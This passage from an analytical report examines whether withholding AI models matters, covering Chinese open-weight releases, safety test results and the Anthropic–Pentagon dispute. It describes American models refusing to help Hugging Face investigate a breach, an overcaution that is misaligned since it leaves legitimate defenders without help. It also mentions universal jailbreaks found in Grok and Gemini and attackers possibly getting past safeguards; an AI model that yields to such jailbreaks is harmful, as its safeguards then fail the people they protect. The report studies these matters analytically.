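The safety non-profit SaferAI reported a starker contrast, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

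These results show that a person who downloads GLM-5.2 faces fewer obstacles than an Anthropic customer. They are weaker evidence about what Z.ai wanted. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers but tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on. Some of the difference comes from those filters, which Z.ai could also put on its hosted service. But CAISI did not try to remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so the tests understate how much help a determined user could get.

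A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to its safeguards. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the Chinese models CAISI tested, GLM-5.2 was probably the hardest to hijack or jailbreak. A leader would overlook much of this variation by assuming that any American competitor would be a safe replacement or that all Chinese ones are equally reckless.

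The strongest evidence of a difference in practice is that Chinese companies continue to publish the weights of their best models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed. The UK's AISI has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Chinese start-ups have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Webster points out that they have too few advanced chips to serve many users while also training their next models. Publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own computers. It also brings attention, which helps the companies attract investors and staff. The American export controls that cause the chip shortage may therefore be one reason for the open releases that worry Washington.

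Official encouragement adds to the incentive. The Beijing Municipal Government celebrated Kimi K3 two days after its launch in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). In *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Meinhardt and Nong judge that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, though they see no guarantee that it will last. Some American companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have also favoured open weights, so the preference is not distinctively Chinese.

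A safety report can also be missing for more than one reason. In 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its systems' most serious risks. Experts told the Post that Chinese firms kept such work private because Beijing was wary of AI risks and the firms feared eroding market confidence. American firms publish theirs partly because it helps them raise money. If so, two companies could run the same tests but look very different to outsiders because only one published the results.

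### Evidence against a simple contrast

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 differently from its predecessor. During the two weeks in August when it held back the weights, it set up tiered access that let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. This was Anthropic's approach with Project Glasswing, on a much shorter timetable. Z.ai published the weights after acknowledging that it would then lose control over how people used the model.

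Z.ai had also deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in simulated environments. Anthropic had described some of Mythos Preview's hacking skills as a by-product of general improvement. On this evidence, Z.ai shared Anthropic's concern but was willing to accept much more risk.

Moonshot went further in October. It removed cyber-related data from the text used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, while keeping general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the removal.

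The share of the test that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model had scored only 33 percent. The score rose by 48 points instead of the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. A model that is good at programming seems to be fairly good at hacking even if nobody teaches it to hack.

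Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch. The company also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is looser than refusing to publish anything dangerous, since it would let Moonshot publish a model that matches a closed American one but does not surpass it.

Z.ai and Moonshot are both based in Beijing, compete for the same users and face the same chip shortage. Yet within about ten weeks, one had trained a model to be better at finding flaws and the other had removed such training. Their choices seem to reflect each company's own judgement more than a shared Chinese attitude.

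DeepSeek announced the most formal limits. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of a policy that sorts unreleased models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control:

- *L1*: the model is weaker than the best open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard assessment.
- *L2*: it equals or surpasses the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from an ethics committee.
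- *L3*: it equals or surpasses the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek would test each model without its filters before publishing the weights, and a model approved for hosted use would still need separate approval for download. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis for L3 models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams and may invite outside experts when necessary.

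The document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), so the policy may not be settled. Still, DeepSeek, the company that did most to popularise Chinese open-weight models, had stated in writing when it would not publish one.

### American example or domestic pressure?

If these companies are following Anthropic's lead, withholding has an effect that the vacuum argument leaves out. The timing and form of their decisions suggest some influence. Z.ai's arrangement for security partners came four months after Glasswing and closely resembled it. The journalist Liu Xiaojie (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, discusses DeepSeek's policy alongside two American decisions from November, OpenAI's to pause some internal training to meet its safety standards and Anthropic's to delay training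 its next model until January. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

Domestic pressure had been building as well. In July, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In mid-October, a week before Moonshot's announcement, the government proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. A company about to publish a model worldwide had an obvious reason to make it worse at hacking. Preparing data and training a model takes time, so Moonshot may have started the work before the proposal appeared, but it could also have anticipated the rules.

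DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both Chinese organisations. This suggests Chinese researchers had developed their own ideas about when a model is too dangerous, although they may have borrowed some from abroad.

The Chinese government has not chosen between openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and stronger awareness of risk. Webster thinks people who quote only the part about open source misread Xi. Beijing could stop the releases, so it evidently considered the risk from the models published by mid-August acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change that judgment, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems to him a more likely reason for Beijing to intervene.

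Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models become nearly as dangerous as Mythos, China may "make the same calculation as the US" and judge them too dangerous to release. China may reach that conclusion independently, since hospitals and power grids in both countries run on vulnerable software.

The American example is also hard to separate from domestic pressure because it contributed to that pressure. The Straits Times reports that concern about Mythos strengthened China's efforts to protect its own AI. Anthropic's decision may therefore have encouraged Chinese restraint partly by frightening officials rather than by setting an example they admired.

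### A closed American model as the threat

Premise 2 assumes that the leader's values are better. Many people in China do not see Anthropic's decision that way, although opinion there is divided. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated a range of reactions from the days after the announcement. The technology outlet GeekPark ran an article defending the decision not to release the model publicly. An anonymous security researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

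Others suspected a commercial motive. Founder Park, which writes for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic warning the world about a danger, offering its own model as the defence, and ranking customers by how much they paid and how closely their values matched its own. "Collecting protection money makes money too," it wrote. The article also predicted that companies behind the frontier would find it harder to catch up if the best models were no longer on sale, because they could not learn from those models' outputs.

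China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made a more practical complaint. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos Preview had found serious flaws. Glasswing's partners could learn of the flaws early and repair their systems, while Chinese companies had to find and fix them alone. This disadvantage shrinks once the software's maintainers publish a fix, which anyone can install. It is larger for software made in China, which no Glasswing partner has a reason to check.

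In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". He argued that American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems, while China could not even look at it. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that Zhou concluded China needs an equivalent as a deterrent. Zhou's company is in an industry that would benefit from such a project. But Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that Chinese officials privately shared the fear that the model could become an offensive weapon.

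Their worry applies even if Anthropic has good intentions. A supplier's values do little to reassure those it excludes, especially if its government can order it to change course. Beijing may see a capability that only American organisations can use as more dangerous than one that everybody has. Zhou's reasoning also suggests that withholding a capability could speed up its replacement by persuading a rival that it needs its own version to be safe.

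Other countries have reason to worry about depending on Washington. The June order that shut down Anthropic's newest models also cut off American allies. Gulf states had a similar concern about weapons, and bought Turkish drones partly to rely less on American protection. Open weights offer some protection because nobody can switch off a model that runs on the user's own computers. According to Guancha, DeepSeek argued in its policy that local use keeps data under the user's control and reduces dependence on any single provider.

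Relying on Chinese models also carries risks. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the alarm that the October export proposal caused among start-ups and research institutions that had built on them. Beijing could block the export of the next model, but users would keep the ones they had already downloaded, a fallback that foreign customers of hosted American models don't have.

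### The defenders' case for open weights

Open weights can also help people who protect computer systems, and supporters gained an example in 2026. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, suffered a breach involving OpenAI's models. Guardrails stopped leading American models from helping it investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

An investigator has to study malicious code and reconstruct what an intruder did, which can look much like planning an attack. A model that refuses anything suspicious will therefore refuse some defenders. GLM-5.2 was the less careful model by CAISI's and SaferAI's measures, but it was the more useful here. The number of refusals does not directly measure how much harm a model prevents.

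Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Moonshot says open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. All three have a commercial interest in open models, but they may still be right.

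Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Attackers have begun to use open tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The disagreement is partly about who would lack access to a model if its weights were not published. A large bank could get access to a closed model through a programme such as Glasswing, and its staff could prove that their work is legitimate. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software, or a security firm in a country Washington distrusts, may have no such option. Wider trusted-access programmes would let more defenders use the model without the weights being published, but the developer would still decide whom to trust.

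### What would show that values made the difference

To support premises 2 and 3, a critic of withholding would have to rule out two other explanations. One is a lag, since Chinese developers may have taken fewer precautions because their models were less dangerous, and may add them as the models improve. Z.ai's behaviour partly fits this explanation, because it published GLM-5.2 without a similar delay and became more cautious with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's tiers would make it a rule to add precautions as models improve.

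Comparing models of equal ability can test whether a lag explains their differences. The American models in CAISI's biology tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 still answered more of the sensitive questions, so weaker hacking ability cannot be the whole explanation. GLM-5.3 is better evidence of a difference in practice. It came close to Mythos Preview in ability, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks, while Anthropic has never published Mythos Preview's.

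The other explanation is incentives. Comparing GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model of similar ability, both without a provider's filters, would remove the effect of how each company sells its product. If the American model refused just as little, the form of release would matter more than the developer's nationality. Researchers could also watch what Chinese companies do when their circumstances change. If a company gets enough chips to serve all its customers and keeps publishing its most dangerous models, a chip shortage no longer explains its choice. If a company stops publishing as soon as a law forbids it, its earlier releases are weak evidence of what it valued.

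Restraint that costs a company money is better evidence of its values than a statement of principles, particularly when no law requires the restraint. Moonshot's data removal comes close to this, because it made the company's product worse at something customters might want. But the proposed export controls were already public, so the company's motive is uncertain.

Showing that the difference changed an outcome is even harder. Investigators would need to know which model an attacker used, whether the leader's model would have refused, and whether the attacker would then have given up or found another way. In the Taiwan case, the public evidence shows only that the attackers used open-source agents. They might have bought access to a closed model through an intermediary and got past its safeguards.

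Hugging Face's investigation meets more of these conditions than any attack described here. American models declined the work, but a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did it, so the company got help it had failed to get elsewhere. This is a single case, and it does not show whether Z.ai's values, incentives or inexperience made the model more permissive. The more permissive supplier also helped the victim of an attack, whereas under the vacuum argument, such suppliers should make things worse.

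## When an AI company refuses a military: Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

Google declined to renew a contract with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in 2018. Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. Other American companies took over both times. Unlike the Gulf states, which had to look for another seller of drones after Washington turned them away, the Pentagon seldom has to look far for AI, because several American companies want its business and it can tell them all which terms it will accept. These cases therefore show how replacement works when rival suppliers are subject to the same laws and one buyer can choose among them.

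### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google joined as a subcontractor that September and helped build software that picked out vehicles and other objects in the footage. Google did not announce the work, which became public when the news site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google said in response that the software only flagged images for people to review. The contract was small, but leaked emails showed managers thought it could grow to as much as $250 million a year.

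More than 4,000 employees signed a letter arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It would still work with armed forces in other fields, such as cybersecurity and training.

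By the end of 2019, Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, had taken over much of the work on Maven, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. Maven then grew well beyond video. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. US forces used it to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. By May 2025 the Pentagon had raised its spending limit for the system to almost $1.3 billion.

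*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a television interview in which Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, described the effect on planning. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week each, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. If that person looked at every strike separately, each would get about 14 seconds. Sankar, whose company sells the system, says that AI does not pick the targets. Still, a rule that bans only weapons with no human involved would permit planning at this speed.

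Maven fits the first three premises of the vacuum argument fairly well. Another company supplied what Google would not, it had fewer objections to targeting, and its product went further than the one Google had worked on. The case is weaker evidence that Google should have stayed. The Pentagon wanted help with targeting, so if Google had kept the contract, it would probably have faced the same demand, and the same anger from its employees, a few years later. It is unknown whether Google's departure delayed the programme, or for how long.

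### Google removes its pledge

Google kept the pledge for less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had gone from a niche research topic to a technology almost as widespread as the mobile phone, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not rule out any particular use.

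This is the vacuum argument applied to countries, since it concerns what happens if democracies fall behind. But after Google left Maven, the work stayed with American companies. Competition at home may better explain Google's change of policy. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir to supply Claude to them. Google's pledge had not become an industry norm, and by 2025 Google was leaving business to rivals who showed no sign of making a similar pledge.

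Google confirmed on 28 April 2026 that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models for classified work. The day before, more than 580 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse, according to The Next Web. About seven times as many had signed a similar letter in 2018, when the workforce was roughly half the size. Google said it was proud to join "a broad consortium" of suppliers, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

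On the same day, Bloomberg reported that Google had quietly dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, so Google may still turn down some weapons work. But other companies cannot follow a limit that a company does not announce.

### The two limits

Anthropic was never opposed to military work. In late 2024 it became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified systems, according to Scientific American, and for some time Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Military and intelligence staff used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and work on cybersecurity, and Palantir built it into Maven.

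By February 2026, Pentagon officials were demanding that AI companies let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, 2026, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*). The officials argued that once the military buys a tool, its own standards and procedures should determine how it uses the tool. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out on 26 February (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

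One was mass surveillance inside the United States, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population.

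The other exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. His objection was mainly technical. He accepted that such weapons might one day become critical for national defence, but said today's models were too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

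Better models would therefore affect the two limits differently. The limit on weapons could end as models improve. Until then, a replacement supplier whose model is equally unreliable takes the same risk, whatever its values. The limit on surveillance would matter more over time, because better models would make the surveillance Amodei described easier.

The dispute was not about anything the military was doing with Claude at the time. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of the models. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that federal law and the department's policies already barred both uses. Beyond that, he argued,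 people have to put some trust in their armed forces, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). If he was right about the law, Anthropic's terms would have added few restrictions, and the dispute was mostly about who would decide on future uses.

### The ban and the blacklist

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. It had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, declare the company a *supply chain risk*, and force the removal of its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei noted that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security.

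On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain designation, which Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. According to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and allowed six months for another provider to take over.

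The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers could carry on as before. Anthropic nevertheless says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The case differs from Google's in 2018, when Google walked away from a contract and the government did not punish it. Anthropic wanted to keep its contract on two conditions, but the Pentagon ended the relationship and tried to keep others from dealing with the company. Anthropic had promised to help with a smooth handover and to keep its models available for as long as the military needed them.

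### What the other companies accepted

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on 27 February that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), which allows a closer comparison than press reports do. The wording of Google's deal comes from The Next Web.

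| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (offered) | Everything except the two limits | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance |
| OpenAI (signed) | "All lawful purposes" | The model will not independently direct them where law or department policy requires human control | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
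| Google (signed) | "Any lawful government purpose" | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | The same wording as for weapons |

Anthropic's limit on weapons would have applied whatever the Pentagon's policy was, while OpenAI's applies only where a law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI's contract cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and calls for human judgement over the use of force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, so Michael's claim that existing policy barred them was too strong.

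OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published passages give a version date only for the directive. Elsewhere they refer to "applicable law", which would normally include laws passed later. The full contract may settle whether later changes apply.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, controls its own filters and classifiers, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers monitor how the model is used. It will not install the model on *edge devices*, meaning hardware in the field such as drones, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need this. The restriction makes such weapons harder to build, since a drone that loses its connection also loses the model. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for weapons that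 stay connected, so the contract wording matters too.

OpenAI's surveillance terms moved closer to Anthropic's within days. The original passage barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information under existing legal authorities, which left room for the data purchases that worried Amodei. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an added clause barring deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for dispute, but the added clause directly addresses the example in Amodei's statement.

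Google accepted weaker terms. The phrase "should not be used for" is closer to advice than a prohibition, and the exception for appropriate human oversight seems to cover mass surveillance as well as weapons. According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, Google has no veto over how the government uses its models and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety settings and filters. Two contracts can therefore both allow lawful use but leave the companies with very different amounts of control.

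Shortly before the deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. Built In describes the wording of that agreement as similar to Google's. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the agreements cover "lawful operational use".

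It is hard for a company to restrain a buyer with that many suppliers by refusing, because the buyer needs only one of them to give way. Suppose each capable company had a 70 percent chance of insisting on a certain limit, and decided independently. The chance that all of them would insist is 24 percent with four companies and about 6 percent with eight. In practice their decisions are not independent, because companies watch each other, and a public stand by one may encourage the rest to insist or scare them out of it. Open-weight models reduce the buyer's dependence further, and Sankar says that the Pentagon now also uses one of these, Nvidia's Nemotron.

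### How long the handover took

OpenAI signed within hours of the ban, but moving the military's work took about seven months. When Hegseth announced the designation, sources told Axios that Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement for Claude (Axios, *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The United States was at war with Iran within days, and its forces reportedly kept using Claude there (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026).

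On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in those operations (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

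Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He expected to finish by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The South Korean journalist Jeong Seung-pil relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The Pentagon had meant to stop by the end of August, but too many systems contained Claude. The BBC's report came 220 days after the ban.

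The quality of the replacements is harder to judge. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. Sankar said the switch had no operational impact. Both have reasons to present the switch as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, and did not compare the models themselves.

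The Pentagon would also have brought in other suppliers if there had been no dispute. Michael said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading developer changes so often. xAI had already signed, and Gemini and ChatGPT were already available on unclassified military systems. Some of the 90 percent would have gone to others anyway and should not count toward the replacement rate.

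### The courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges under those laws go to courts in different cities, so the company had to sue twice. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation. In April the appeals court in Washington let the other stand while it considered the case. As MeriTalk explained, this shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but left it free to work with other agencies. Contractors could still use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon.

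On 27 August, Lin permanently struck down the first designation. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers (CNN, quoted by the blogger CDR Salamander, 2026, in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*), but in her view it may not punish a company for its opinions about AI safety.

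The Washington court upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected the claim of retaliation and held that the Pentagon had reasonably treated Anthropic as a risk. He cited Hegseth's concern about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

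Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would give the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

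### Did anything change besides the supplier?

The handover supports the view that Anthropic's refusal changed little except the supplier. The Pentagon kept its AI, and the new contracts allow all lawful uses. But the 90 percent figure covers work Anthropic was already doing, nearly all of which it was willing to continue. It does not show whether anyone has supplied AI for the two uses Anthropic ruled out, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Finding out would require records of how the military has used the new models, and most of those would be secret.

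The comparison also depends on which terms were available to Anthropic. The Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's two limits, so if the only alternative was to supply Claude for any lawful use, its refusal did not deprive the public of those limits. The replacement suppliers' contracts contain at least some restrictions, including several in OpenAI's. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to make the same terms available to Anthropic. If Anthropic could have had them, it gave up the chance to enforce similar limits itself when it refused. OpenAI says it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. According to *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), emails released in court show that the two sides were arguing over guardrails rather than access.

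It is easier to establish that the refusal delayed the Pentagon. The Pentagon missed its own six-month deadline by more than a month and spent part of a war depending on a supplier it had declared a risk. How much this harmed operations is unclear from the dates, and Anthropic limited the disruption by continuing to serve. Anthropic was not seeking a delay, and seven months would have done little for the public unless someone used the time to write a rule.

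There is some evidence that the dispute drew attention to the missing rule. OpenAI added its clause on purchased data four days after Amodei's statement, and Google's contract names the two subjects Anthropic had raised. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to the department about the risk of misuse under the eight agreements and about what Congress and the public know of how the military uses the tools. Altman held similar views before the ban, so OpenAI might have asked for limits anyway. The timing of the data clause makes Anthropic's influence plausible, but establishing it would require the two companies' negotiating records.

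### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main objection was about authority. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability, as Fortune (2026) reported. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not the head of a software company. Military planners also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, soldiers could find that one program carried out an order that another blocked.

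Amodei replied that his exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. Ruling out a use in advance by contract does differ from switching off a model in the middle of a battle. But if the parties disagree about whether a particular operation falls within an exception, whoever interprets the contract has some power over that operation.

The Pentagon has not applied its principle consistently. OpenAI says the Pentagon agreed to let it run its own classifiers to check that nobody crosses the red lines, and to let it end the contract if the government breaks the terms. A supplier with those powers could also block a lawful request. Either the Pentagon accepts some vendor control, or OpenAI has less control than it describes.

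The argument for deferring to elected government is also strongest where lawmakers have decided something. Amodei complained that they had not yet considered what AI makes possible with purchased data. European law leaves a gap here too, because the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. These gaps do not give a company the right to legislate in lawmakers' place, but a company that drops its limits in deference to the law may be doing so where no law exists yet.

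The record of contracts and dates can correct some of the factual claims on either side, such as whether current policy bans autonomous weapons, but it can't settle who ought to set the limits. Lin's distinction is useful here because someone can think the Pentagon was entitled to find a supplier that accepted its terms and still object to the blacklist.

### Will others refuse?

The blacklist could weaken future restraint more than the replacement did. A company can estimate in advance what losing one contract would cost, but not what it would lose if military contractors might also stop being its customers, and its investors may not want to take that risk. Anthropic made this argument to the appeals court, warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

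The other companies' actions fit this worry but do not confirm it. Eight of them signed within about nine weeks of the ban, and Google, which signed after OpenAI, accepted looser wording. But Google had given up its pledge a year before anyone punished Anthropic, and most of the eight already sold to the military, so their contracts may reflect commercial plans more than fear. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation, which a very frightened company might have avoided doing.

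The government's conduct has made the threat less clear. In May it defended the designation in court while looking for ways to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) found the administration divided over the company. Anthropic may have been able to refuse partly because other parts of the government wanted its most powerful model. A smaller company with an ordinary product would have less protection.

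Researchers could test whether the ban deterred companies from seeking firmer limits by comparing Pentagon contracts signed before and after it, and by asking companies which terms they considered and dropped. If the full court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic, researchers could also watch how companies respond. If companies begin to ask for firmer limits, fear of punishment was probably holding some of them back. If they keep signing the same terms, competition for the Pentagon's business is the more likely reason they accept them.

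## Whether staying a supplier preserves influence: nuclear technology and AI chips

Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its two limits because the Pentagon had other suppliers. A supplier has a better chance of getting its limits accepted when its customer would struggle to replace it. The vacuum argument's fourth premise, that taking part keeps worse suppliers out or improves the outcome, relies on such cases. The American return to drone exports gave that premise little support, but civilian nuclear technology is a more favourable test. For decades the United States sold reactors and fuel partly to gain a say in what its customers did with them.

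### How dependence becomes leverage

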